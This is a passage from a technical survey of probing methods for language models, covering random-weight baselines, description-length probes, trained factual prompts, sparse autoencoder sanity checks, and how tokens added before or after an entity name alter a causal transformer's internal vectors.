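They estimated this for BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, using fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, as the baseline. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and slightly negative in the other six. The true gain cannot be negative, so the probes must have had too little data to find everything in BERT's vectors. For grammatical relations between words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by at most 12%. Garg's floor for coordinates serves much the same purpose as the fastText baseline.

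### Measuring how hard the probe had to work

Voita and Titov's description length measures how easily a probe can extract information. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors.

In the version that is easiest to run, the sender transmits the labels in growing blocks. The first block, 0.1% of the data, goes out without any help from a probe. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and the probe's predictions determine the cost of the next block. With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ examples in the first block and $B$ blocks in all, the total is

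$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $b-1$ blocks gives to the correct label of example $j$. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label to which it gave one in a thousand costs about ten. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe finds it early and the remaining blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, every new word is expensive.

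Code length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, separates real tags from random ones where accuracy fails. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so its selectivity (real-tag accuracy minus random-tag accuracy) was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

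Voita and Titov also tested random weights by keeping ELMo's trained embeddings and replacing everything above them with random matrices. One task was to label a named entity with one of 18 types, such as "location" for "Wind Cave". Sending the labels for the 128,738 training examples without a probe would take $128{,}738 \times \log_2 18$ bits, or about 537 kilobits.

| Vectors given to the probe | Accuracy | Description length |
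|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings only | 92.3% | 40 kilobits |
| Random first layer above them | 93.5% | 35 kilobits |
| Trained first layer above them | 95.0% | 27 kilobits |

They argue that description length reveals a difference between trained and random layers that accuracy hides. For this task, description length has less of an advantage over accuracy than it first appears. The trained layer's code is 23% shorter than the random layer's, but its error rate is also 23% lower (5.0% against 6.5%). More importantly, the embeddings do well alone, so most of what the probe needs to recognise a location is in the tokens before ELMo uses any context.

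### Variable probing of arithmetic problems

The random-weights control matters most when the probe has many trainable parameters. In a 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Xu and colleagues, including Allen-Zhu, applied this control to a probe that changes the model's input. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on generated word problems. Each problem lists quantities, such as the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio, and states how they depend on one another. For example, one quantity might equal 13 and another might be the sum of two others. The sentences appear in random order. The training solutions compute only the quantities needed for the final answer. The models solved about 99% of new problems of the kinds they had trained on, almost always without unnecessary steps.

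The researchers wanted to know whether a model works out which quantities it needs before it starts writing. An ordinary linear probe has no way of asking about one particular quantity, and there are around 100,000 possible descriptions. They therefore put the description into the input:

1. Cut the text off at the point of interest, for example straight after the question.
2. Add a start token, the description of a quantity and an end token.
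3. Read the last layer's output at the end token and train a linear classifier on it, for example to predict whether the answer requires this quantity.
4. Along with the classifier, train a rank-8 update to the embedding matrix. All the other weights stay frozen.

They call this variable probing. The embedding update works the same way as in the biography probes, and with that vocabulary it has $51{,}024 \times 8 = 408{,}192$ parameters. Besides necessity, they probed for whether one quantity depends on another, whether the model has already computed a quantity, what its value is, and whether the model could compute it next. A sixth probe tested whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to compute.

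For the control, they trained the same kind of probe on a transformer with random weights. They argue that if the pretrained model scores significantly higher, all or nearly all of the signal must come from the pretrained weights. The pretrained model did score higher on all six properties, except on some of the hardest problems, which were longer than any it had seen in training.

The control was needed because the probe, though small, was trained for long enough that it could learn a good deal about how such problems work. On the easier of the two datasets, its training ran for 100,000 steps of 256 examples each, or 25.6 million examples. Pretraining the whole model on that dataset also took 100,000 steps, with batches twice as large.

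The probes should be compared with constant guessing as well as with a random model. Most pairs of quantities do not depend on each other, so always answering "no" is right 83% of the time. When the question is whether a quantity is both necessary and ready to compute, "no" is right 92% of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on only the cases where the correct answer was "yes", on which always answering "no" scores zero. On the easier dataset, with the question placed last, accuracy on these cases was at least 99% for dependence at every problem length. For whether a quantity was necessary and ready, it fell from 99.7% on problems like those in training to 93.4% on the longest.

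When the researchers swapped in a new question, the model sometimes computed quantities it did not need. One batch of correct solutions contained 332 of these, and the probe had classified 227 of them as necessary. Across all quantities in such problems, the probe was right 93.4% of the time. A probe that had learned to solve the problems by itself would have no particular reason to make the same mistakes as the model. Some problems may simply confuse both, but the overlap still links the probe to the model's behaviour, which a comparison with random weights cannot do.

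Comparing a trained model with a random one also cannot establish the timing of the trained model's computation. The description comes after the problem, so the trained model might compute the dependence only when it reaches the description, and the random model would fail whether the computation happened then or earlier.

### Trained factual prompts on a random model

A random model confirmed the result in variable probing, but Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used one to expose a problem with a line of research on facts. Researchers had been using LAMA to measure which facts BERT has stored. This benchmark includes up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as birthplace or employer, and BERT has to fill in the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". Since a clumsy sentence might fail to bring out a fact that BERT has stored, researchers treated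 the score as a lower limit and began to search for better prompts.

OptiPrompt, from Zhong and colleagues, replaces the words of the prompt with soft tokens. It trains one set for each relation on 800 facts about that relation, none of which are in the test, while BERT's weights stay frozen. On the full 34,039 test facts, hand-written prompts got 31.1% right. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for the best ordinary tokens, got 42.2%, and OptiPrompt got 48.6%.

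One control tests whether BERT knows at least 48.6% of the facts, as its score with trained prompts suggests. It uses prompts trained in the same way for a BERT with random weights. The control results come from a slightly smaller set of facts.

| Method | Pretrained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 30.6% | not tested |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
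| Fine-tuning the whole model | 51.9% | 19.8% |

A random network contains no facts, so its 19.9% score must come from the facts used for training. Most of these successes need only a constant answer for each relation, since always giving the most common training answer scores 17.3% overall. For example, the answer is "Antarctica" for 72% of the test questions about continents and "French" for 60% of those about native languages.

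Names also help predict the answers. A simple statistical model that links the words in a name to answers, with no neural network, reached 24.6%. For manufacturers it scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for always giving the same answer, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer. For membership of organisations it scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2%, because anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Facts about some entities can thus predict facts about others, so holding out the tested entities is not enough to stop a probe from learning the answers. The invented biographies avoid this problem only because their attributes are unrelated to the names.

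Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't measure how much BERT knows. BERT may well know some of the facts that the random model guessed correctly, and a prompt for the pretrained model may exploit more regularities than one for a random network. Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test, calling a fact easy if the statistical model could predict it, or if a BERT with random weights or random embeddings could after fine-tuning. About 31% of the facts were easy.

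| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt beats hand-written prompts by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. The 8.7-point gain is the better evidence that it retrieves facts the hand-written prompts miss, although some hard facts might still be predictable in ways the three models didn't find. Training can also make a prompt worse. With prompts from both trained methods, BERT placed Snowdon, a Welsh mountain, in Antarctica.

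Random-weight controls can also help explain why one model outscores another. With OptiPrompt, the larger version of BERT scored 52.7% and the smaller one 50.8%. With random weights, the larger version scored slightly lower than the smaller one, 19.3% against 19.9%, so its lead is unlikely to come from being better at learning from the training facts.

### What a failed random model establishes

When a probe succeeds on a trained model and the same procedure fails on a random one, researchers often conclude that pretraining supplied the information. The inference needs four premises:

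1. If the input gave the answer away, the probe could have used it on the random model too.
2. The probe's training worked equally well on both models.
3. The activations of both models suit the probe equally well, including in their scale.
4. What pretraining added was the fact itself, and not something that helps the probe to guess it.

For single tokens, the first premise is often reasonable, because random networks preserve a lot of their input. In a transformer, the embedding remains part of every layer output. Even a layer that scrambles its input with an invertible random matrix $B$ loses nothing that a linear probe could read. For any probe weights $w$,

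$$w \cdot x = \left(B^{-\top} w\right) \cdot (Bx)$$

so a probe with the weights $B^{-\top}w$ gives the same answers after the scrambling.

This is why a probe can do almost as well on a random network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang ran trained word vectors through untrained recurrent layers, and a linear probe read parts of speech from the result with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% from the second recurrent layer of the trained ELMo. The same probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained network but only 65.2% on the trained layer, so it apparently relied on recognising words in the first case and more on what ELMo had computed in the second. The close part-of-speech scores are therefore not evidence that the trained layer had learned almost nothing.

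The first premise may not hold for names with several tokens. A trained model gathers information about the whole name at its last token, while a random model does not systematically favour the name's tokens over the rest of the text. A probe at "Tower" may therefore receive the full name's spelling from the trained model but only a diluted version from the random one. The trained model would then score higher on place names even if it added no geographic information. Garg's baseline, which reads the full spelling directly, tests this better than random weights do. A fully random model also lacks anything learned in the embeddings, such as an association between "Tuscany" and "Florence". Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights tests whether such associations are enough for the probe to succeed.

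AutoPrompt is a reason to be cautious about the second premise. It learned answers from its training facts, even though it scored 0% on the random BERT, where its search did not work. On the pretrained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer, such as IBM for employers, more than 95% of the time. A fair control needs its own learning rate and enough training, and preferably a stronger learner as well. For manufacturers, OptiPrompt on the random model never exceeded the 8.9% scored by always giving the same answer, while fine-tuning the random model reached 70.2%.

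Scale is easy to overlook. Suppose the random model's activations are $c$ times smaller than the trained model's but otherwise equally informative. To make the same predictions, a linear probe needs weights $c$ times larger, and the penalty in ridge regression becomes

$$\lambda\|cw\|^2 = c^2\lambda\|w\|^2$$

With $c = 10$, the penalty is a hundred times larger, which alone may make the probe on the random model fail. Rescaling both sets of activations to the same variance and choosing $\lambda$ separately for each model removes most of this disadvantage.

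The fourth premise is the hardest to establish for real entities, because pretraining teaches a model general associations along with specific facts. A model might learn which surnames are common in Poland without learning anything about a particular Pole, and a probe for nationality would then beat any random control. A stricter baseline is a model trained on similar text that leaves out the facts in question. If the probe does just as well on that model, it is using general associations.

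### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The same controls have recently cast doubt on a popular tool that needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any given token. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and hope that it stands for something the model represents, such as French landmarks. To check this at scale, they have one language model write an explanation of when a latent is active. A model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

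In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of them. In one version they redrew all the weights, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the model before its first training step.

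In many settings, the latents from the random models were about as easy to explain as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest model and narrow for the largest. Scores dropped to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding. So these latents seem to be explainable mainly because a token has the same embedding each time it appears, and random layers preserve that consistency.

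On several measures, the models with redrawn weights were more like the trained model than the model before training was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing kept the scale of the trained weights.

A different measurement, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the random models most latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. A latent that is active on the word "Paris" could therefore come from a random network, but one that is active at the end of both "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" would be much harder to get without training, since the two names share no words.

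Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline, the directions $d_j$ were fixed at random values. In another, the weights that decide when each latent is active were fixed at random values. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

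| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single latents that match a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions a model uses.

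Some of the soft-frozen baseline's success may be due to learning, because training can turn its random starting directions a long way towards real features. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the model used in the main experiments, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, because its vectors have 2,304 entries.

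In the targeted edits, Korznikov and colleagues could change facts roughly as well with a partly random dictionary as with the learned one, so a successful edit doesn't show that the learned dictionary has isolated the direction for a fact. These results are not evidence against the presence of facts in the language model's activations, because the model itself was trained in all of the comparisons that used real activations.

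## When added tokens change the model's computation

A random-weight control helps show where a probe's answer came from, but a probe can pass it and still greatly change the vectors it was meant to measure. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) built such a probe from GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. To classify "Disney" in a sentence, they put 200 trained vectors before the sentence. They added a separator, "Disney" again and an end token after it. The model then had to predict a label such as "organisation".

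This probe labelled 93.8% of entities correctly, compared with 88.4% for a small neural network trained on saved vectors. On a GPT-2 with random weights it scored 15.9%, the same as always giving the most common label, while the neural network still reached 35.9%. The trained vectors evidently learned little by themselves. But Li and colleagues suggest that these vectors work so well because they modify the model's internal vectors and steer it towards the task. The 93.8% was therefore measured with 200 vectors, which no ordinary text contains, placed before the text about an entity such as Disney.

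Whether added tokens alter the vectors at a name depends mainly on which side of the name they are on.

### Tokens after the name

Take a text of $n$ tokens that ends in "The Eiffel Tower", and a second text with the same $n$ tokens followed by some extra ones. In a causally masked model with fixed weights, every layer output at the first $n$ positions is the same for both texts. This result needs six premises:

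1. The tokenizer cuts the shared text the same way both times. (An "s" typed directly after "Tower" could change the last token.)
2. Each shared token starts from the same vector, so neither its embedding nor any position vector changes.
3. Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions.
4. Every other operation, including normalisation and the MLP, uses only the vector at its own position.
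5. Both runs use the same weights in every layer and involve no randomness.
6. The arithmetic is exact.

The proof goes layer by layer. Let $x$ stand for vectors in the first run and $\tilde{x}$ for vectors in the second. Before the first layer, premises 1 and 2 give $\tilde{x}_i^0 = x_i^0$ for all $i \le n$.

Now suppose that the two runs agree at all of the first $n$ positions after layer $\ell-1$. At a position $i \le n$ in layer $\ell$, an attention head computes

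$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ depends on the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ and, in many models, on the distance between them. The value $v_j$ is a projection of the vector at $j$. Both sums stop at $i$, so they include only shared positions, where the vectors entering the layer are the same in both runs. Each head's output is therefore the same in both runs, and so is the attention output. The MLP then receives the same input and returns the same output. Adding the attention and MLP outputs to the previous vector gives $\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell}$. Since the vectors at shared positions are the same before the first layer, they are the same after every layer.

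The mask has to keep the extra tokens out of the denominator of the attention average as well as the numerator. Otherwise, an extra token with a value of zero would still take attention weight from the other tokens and shrink the output.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) call this property prefix invariance in *The Mask Is Not the Model*. To test it, they ran each model twice on 48 tokens, changing only the last token, and recorded the largest difference at the earlier positions after every layer. The difference was exactly zero for all eight models in their main survey, including Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-0.6B.

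Two other models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B, failed on longer texts. Both combine attention with state-space layers, which pass information forward through a running summary and process the text in chunks. In a widely used implementation of both models, a sum over the wrong index lets later tokens affect earlier ones. Nemotron-H uses chunks of 128 tokens, and the difference was zero for texts up to that length but 0.74 for a text of 192 tokens. Correcting the faulty lines brought it back to zero. The attention masks were correct, so premise 3 held and premise 4 failed. The fault would not affect a short prompt about the Eiffel Tower, but it could affect a name deep inside a long document. Kim and colleagues did not test the faster GPU version of the same layers, which may not have the fault.

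### Four ways to break the proof

Premise 3 doesn't hold for bidirectional attention. Each sum then runs over the whole text, so an appended token can change the vector at "Tower" in the first layer. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li queried their bidirectional model in *Physics of Language Models* by appending as many mask tokens as the answer has tokens, and the vectors at the person's name could depend on all of them. BERT is also bidirectional, so the soft tokens in OptiPrompt can change the vectors at a name whether they come before or after it.

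A retrained embedding layer violates premise 2. Allen-Zhu and Li's update can change the starting vectors of "Anya" and "Forger", which occur in the probe's training data. The frozen layers then compute from altered inputs. The update's low rank restricts the directions of the change but not its size. With a separate update for each attribute, the employer probe and the birth-city probe may measure different vectors at the same name.

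Ye and colleagues, who use a similar update for arithmetic problems in *Physics of Language Models*, call it arguably the minimum change needed for a probe with new special tokens. But a researcher could make a smaller change by training only the embedding of an end token and leaving the word embeddings unchanged. The proof would then apply to the name again, if no new token came before it.

Some mixture-of-experts models break premise 4. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Usually the router picks a token's experts from that token's vector alone, which is called token-choice routing. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that token-choice routing preserves causality, while expert-choice routing does not.

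In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and picks "E", with a score of 0.6, and "Tower", with 0.5. If we append a token that scores 0.8, the expert drops "Tower", whose MLP output changes even though it never attends to the new token. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) points out the same problem for a design in which the highest-scoring tokens go through a block and the rest skip it.

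Models can use this leak. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model in which experts chose tokens from one chunk at a time. With chunks of 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally low. Shuffling the tokens across the batch before the experts chose removed this drop, which suggests that the model had been using information about upcoming tokens.

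Token-choice routing can also let added tokens affect earlier ones if each expert has a maximum load. The model in *OpenMoE* (2024) drops the tokens that arrive last when an expert is full, so a token appended to a text cannot displace an earlier one from the same text. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) includes a rule that drops tokens by score regardless of order, so an appended token could displace the name. According to *DiFR* (2025), the experts available to a token can also depend on which other sequences the server is processing at the time. One remedy, in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026), is to compare each token's score with a cutoff instead of ranking it against other tokens.

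Finally, no computer satisfies premise 6, because computers round their results. If we keep three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, since 1004 rounds down both times, but $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. The result therefore depends on the order in which the numbers are added. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that in GPU programs this order depends on the size of the input, which varies with the number of requests a server handles together. The results can therefore differ without any randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a model can give identical results every time for one batch and slightly different results for another.

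Appending a token also makes the input longer, which can alter the last digits of the vectors at "Tower" even if the mask works perfectly. Kim and colleagues avoided this by replacing a token instead of adding one. Higher precision reduces rounding differences, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does not guarantee identical results. The effect is probably minor for most probes, since *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size barely changes activations at the positions of the prompt.

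### Tokens before the name

The mask gives a name no protection from tokens in front of it. Suppose we put a marker token $p$ at the very start of the text and look at one attention head at "Tower". Without the marker, its output is

$$o = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The marker adds one term to each sum:

$$o' = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j + e^{s_p} v_p}{Z + e^{s_p}} = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s_p}}\,o + \frac{e^{s_p}}{Z + e^{s_p}}\,v_p$$

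The fraction in front of $v_p$ is the attention weight on the marker. If we call it $w$, the result is

$$o' = (1 - w)\,o + w\,v_p$$

For example, take two original tokens with scores of 0 and values of 1 and 3. Each gets half of the attention, so the output is 2. Now add a marker with score $\ln 2$ and value 6. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{\ln 2} = 2$, the marker's weight is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + 1 + 2} = 0.5$$

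and the output becomes $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 4$. Adding up the three tokens directly gives the same answer: $(1 + 3 + 2 \times 6)/4 = 4$.

The attention weight alone does not tell us how much the output changes, because

$$o' - o = w\,(v_p - o)$$

If the marker's value were 2 instead of 6, the marker would still take half of the attention, but the output would stay at 2. If its value were 0, the output would fall to 1.

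He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this formula for prefix tuning, which adapts a frozen model by giving its attention heads extra trained vectors to attend to. With several such vectors, $w$ is their total weight and $v_p$ is the weighted average of their values. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced the method with trained vectors at every layer, and found that results were significantly worse when only the input embeddings were trained. Prompt tuning, from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), adds trained vectors only to the embedded input. Soft tokens are also added only there, so their direct effect starts in the first layer and the frozen model computes what follows.

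### Why the formula is simplest in the first layer

The derivation assumes that the marker does not change the original scores and values. This is true in the first layer of a model with relative positions, where attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. The first layer works on the embeddings, which do not yet contain any information from the marker, and moving "E" and "Tower" one place to the right does not change the distance between them.

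In the original GPT-2, each token's starting vector includes a code for its absolute position. Adding a marker at the start gives every later token a new code, so the original tokens' attention scores and values change before any attention takes place. In the GPT-2 models they probed, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced these codes with rotary positions, which make scores depend on the distance between tokens.

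The marker's position also matters. Inserting it between "I visited" and "the Eiffel Tower" increases the distance from "Tower" to "visited" by one token, which can change the attention score between them even in the first layer. Inserting it after the model's own start token also increases the distance from that token to the name.

From the second layer on, the original tokens have already absorbed something from the marker. Their scores and values may be different, so the formula becomes

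$$o' = (1 - w)\,\tilde{o} + w\,v_p$$

where $\tilde{o}$ is the output that the head would compute from the altered vectors of the original tokens. Suppose the two tokens in the example keep their values of 1 and 3, but their scores change from 0 and 0 to 0 and $\ln 3$. The second token now gets three times as much attention as the first, and $\tilde{o}$ is 2.5 instead of 2 before we count the marker itself. A marker could not cause this in the first layer, because there it scales down the weights of all the original tokens equally. He and colleagues make the general point in a footnote, noting that a change to one hidden vector indirectly influences all those computed from it.

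### The special role of the first token

Many models already have a token in front of every text that receives most of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the start marker, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, this marker also had the smallest value vector. The formula shows what follows from this combination. With $w = 0.8$ and $v_p$ close to zero,

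$$o' \approx 0.2\,o$$

so the head writes only a fifth of what it would write without the marker. Barbero and colleagues argue that models use the sink in this way to stop tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the vectors of other tokens in Gemma 7B much more if they had removed the start marker. A sink may do more than absorb attention, though. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that it also carries global information that shapes the output.

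Leaving out the start marker can therefore disturb a name as much as adding a token does. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of attention heads that give the first position more than 30% of their attention. Removing the start marker reduced this share from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, with almost all of the change in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%.

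Llama keeps its attention sink because it turns whatever token comes first into one. The first token can attend only to itself, which makes its attention output easy to recognise. Within two layers, the MLPs make its vector very long and push it in nearly the same direction for every text. This would be a serious problem for a probe that reads a one-token name such as "France" with nothing before it, because the first token would also be the last entity token, and its vector would point in almost the same direction whatever the name was.

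Extra copies of the start marker also affect a model's predictions, even though they carry no meaning. Peng and colleagues put eight copies in front of web texts instead of one, and the models predicted the actual words less well. The loss, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 2.66 to 2.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.44 to 2.91 in Mistral-7B. The plain run used for comparison should therefore begin the way the model's ordinary inputs do.

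### Disturbance and elicitation

Disturbance occurs when added tokens or modules change the vectors at the name. When the six premises hold, an appended token cannot change those vectors, but its own vector can still contain information that they do not. This is elicitation, in which the probe's input prompts the model to compute the answer at the position where the probe reads.

Suppose we append an end marker to "The Eiffel Tower" and a probe reads "Paris" from it. The vector at "Tower" may already have contained "Paris", which an attention head then copied to the marker. Or that vector may have identified only the landmark, and later blocks looked up the city at the marker. In both cases, the probe's score could be the same, and the marker would leave the vector at "Tower" unchanged.

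Allen-Zhu and Li noticed a similar effect in ordinary biographies. Their probes read a person's birth date more accurately after phrases such as "was born on". Those words come after the name and cannot change its vectors, so the improvement must come from what the model computes at the later positions.

When the added text comes before the name and the probe reads at the name, the text can disturb the model's computation by eliciting the fact. For example, a question about cities placed before "The Eiffel Tower" might cause the model to retrieve "Paris" at "Tower". The vector there would then differ from the one produced without the question because it contains the answer.

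A trained prefix can also help the model learn new answers. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested their probe on random part-of-speech tags, a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. It got 74.5% of the tags right on pretrained GPT-2 but only 7.7% on GPT-2 with random weights. The probe needed the pretrained weights to succeed, even though those weights could not contain the invented tags. Higher accuracy on a pretrained model than on a random one is therefore not enough to show that pretraining supplied a fact.

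Elicitation is a serious problem for the claim that "Paris" appears at the token "Tower" while the model reads an ordinary sentence, because that claim depends on where the recall happens. It isn't a problem if the claim is only that the model can recall the city when given the name.

### What each kind of probe changes

The table assumes a causal model that satisfies the other premises, except where the probe itself breaks one.

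| Probe | Vectors at the name | Where the answer may arise because of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on saved vectors | Unchanged | Nowhere in the model |
| Marker after the name, word embeddings fixed | Unchanged | At the marker |
| Marker or soft tokens before the name | Can change from the first layer | At the name and after it |
| Position-based probing | Can change from the embeddings on | At any position, through the altered embeddings |
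| Query-based probing | Can change through both the embeddings and the start token | At the name and the end token |
| Variable probing | Can change through the embeddings | In the problem text, the added description and the end token |
| Saved vector and soft token in a new run | Unchanged in the original run | In the new run |
| Saved vector in a second language model | Unchanged in the measured model | In the second model |

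Query-based probing uses both markers and embedding updates, but they are separate interventions. Adding a fixed marker after the name does not change the name itself, whereas an embedding update can change it without adding a token, as in position-based probing.

Which row a soft token belongs in depends on its position. When Morand and colleagues gave the model the original text again, they put the saved vector and the soft token after it. The proof also applies to this second run, so the vectors at the name are the same as in the first. The probe can still elicit the name by prompting the model to find it and copy it at the end, but it doesn't disturb those vectors.

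Inserting a saved vector into a separate run doesn't affect the original run, but activation patching deliberately changes the run under study. A patch at "is", which comes after the name, leaves the vectors at "Tower" unchanged for the same reason that appended tokens do. If the patch is at "E" instead, it can affect the vectors at every later token, including "Tower".

### Comparing states with and without the probe

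Disturbance is easy to measure directly. The researcher runs the plain text through the original model and saves the vectors at the name after every layer. A second run includes the probe's tokens and any retrained embeddings. For each layer, the relative difference is

$$D_{\ell} = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{name}} \frac{\|\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} - x_i^{\ell}\|}{\|x_i^{\ell}\|}$$

The comparison has to match tokens rather than position numbers, since "Tower" moves to the right when a marker comes before it. The embeddings count as layer 0.

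The first layer with a difference gives a clue to the cause. A difference at layer 0 points to new embeddings or absolute position codes. One that begins at layer 1 suggests an added token that the name can attend to, and one that begins later could come from a routing effect.

Running query-based probing with the original and the updated embeddings, each with and without the markers, would separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the update. All four runs should start the text in the model's usual way, so that the name does not become the attention sink in only some of them.

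A small difference may be only rounding error. One check is to run the plain text in batches of different sizes and measure how much the vectors vary. Kim and colleagues used a more informative test. They added noise of increasing strength to a later token and measured the response at earlier ones. As the noise grew from 0.0001 to 1, the response in Zamba2 rose from about 0.00003 to 0.0075, so information from the later token was reaching the earlier ones. In a Granite model, the response stayed near 0.00001 throughout, which indicates rounding error.

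A difference of zero also needs to be checked. Three Falcon-H1 models appeared to pass Kim and colleagues' test perfectly because the software had loaded them in a way that made them give the same output for any input. The researchers discovered this because the test also missed every fault they had planted in these models. For an entity probe, a simple equivalent is to replace a word before the name and confirm that $D_{\ell}$ rises above zero.

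The size of $D_{\ell}$ does not show whether the fact itself has changed. For that, the researcher can take a linear probe trained on plain vectors and apply it to both runs. Its scores differ by

$$W(\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} - x_i^{\ell})$$

so a large disturbance may leave the score for "Paris" as it was, while a small one in the wrong direction can change it.

None of these comparisons can detect elicitation at an appended token, because appending a token doesn't change the vectors at the name. The researcher has to probe the name in the plain run and compare that score with the score at the marker. If only the probe at the marker finds "Paris", the model may have looked up the city there, or the vector at "Tower" may contain it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Blocking the marker's attention to the name in all but the last layer and retraining the probe would help to decide between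 these explanations. If the probe still succeeded, the model would have had only the last layer's attention block and MLP in which to do the lookup at the marker.

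## Tests that vary the context around a name

Text before a name can change the vectors at the name, since the causal mask blocks only later text. To test whether the change is large enough to affect a probe's reading, researchers have kept the name the same and varied the text around it.

### Prompts before places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark expected the surrounding text to matter little. A model that reads from left to right computes the vector at "Tower" before it reads any question that follows about the Eiffel Tower, so training should favor a vector that is useful for any such question. To test this, they ran their lists of names through Llama-2 several times, changing the input each time, and compared how well probes did on the new vectors with how well they did when the input was only a start marker and the name.

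| Change to the input | Effect on the probe's $R^2$ in the largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|
| Ask for the fact before the name ("What is the latitude and longitude of") | Little or none |
| Add a hint that the place is in the US or New York City | Little or none |
| Put ten random tokens before the name | Clear drop |
| Write the name in capital letters | Smaller drop |
| Read at a full stop added after a headline | Clear gain |

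They plotted these results without listing exact values, so the table can give only the direction and rough order of the effects. Capital letters probably interfere with how the model combines the pieces of a name. The full stop instead moves the point of reading and leaves the headline's own vectors unchanged.

The drop from random tokens surprised Gurnee and Tegmark, but it may have a simple cause. Suppose that a question before the name adds the same vector $\delta$ to the vector $h_i$ of every place. A probe fitted to the new vectors can cancel the shift by changing its constant term:

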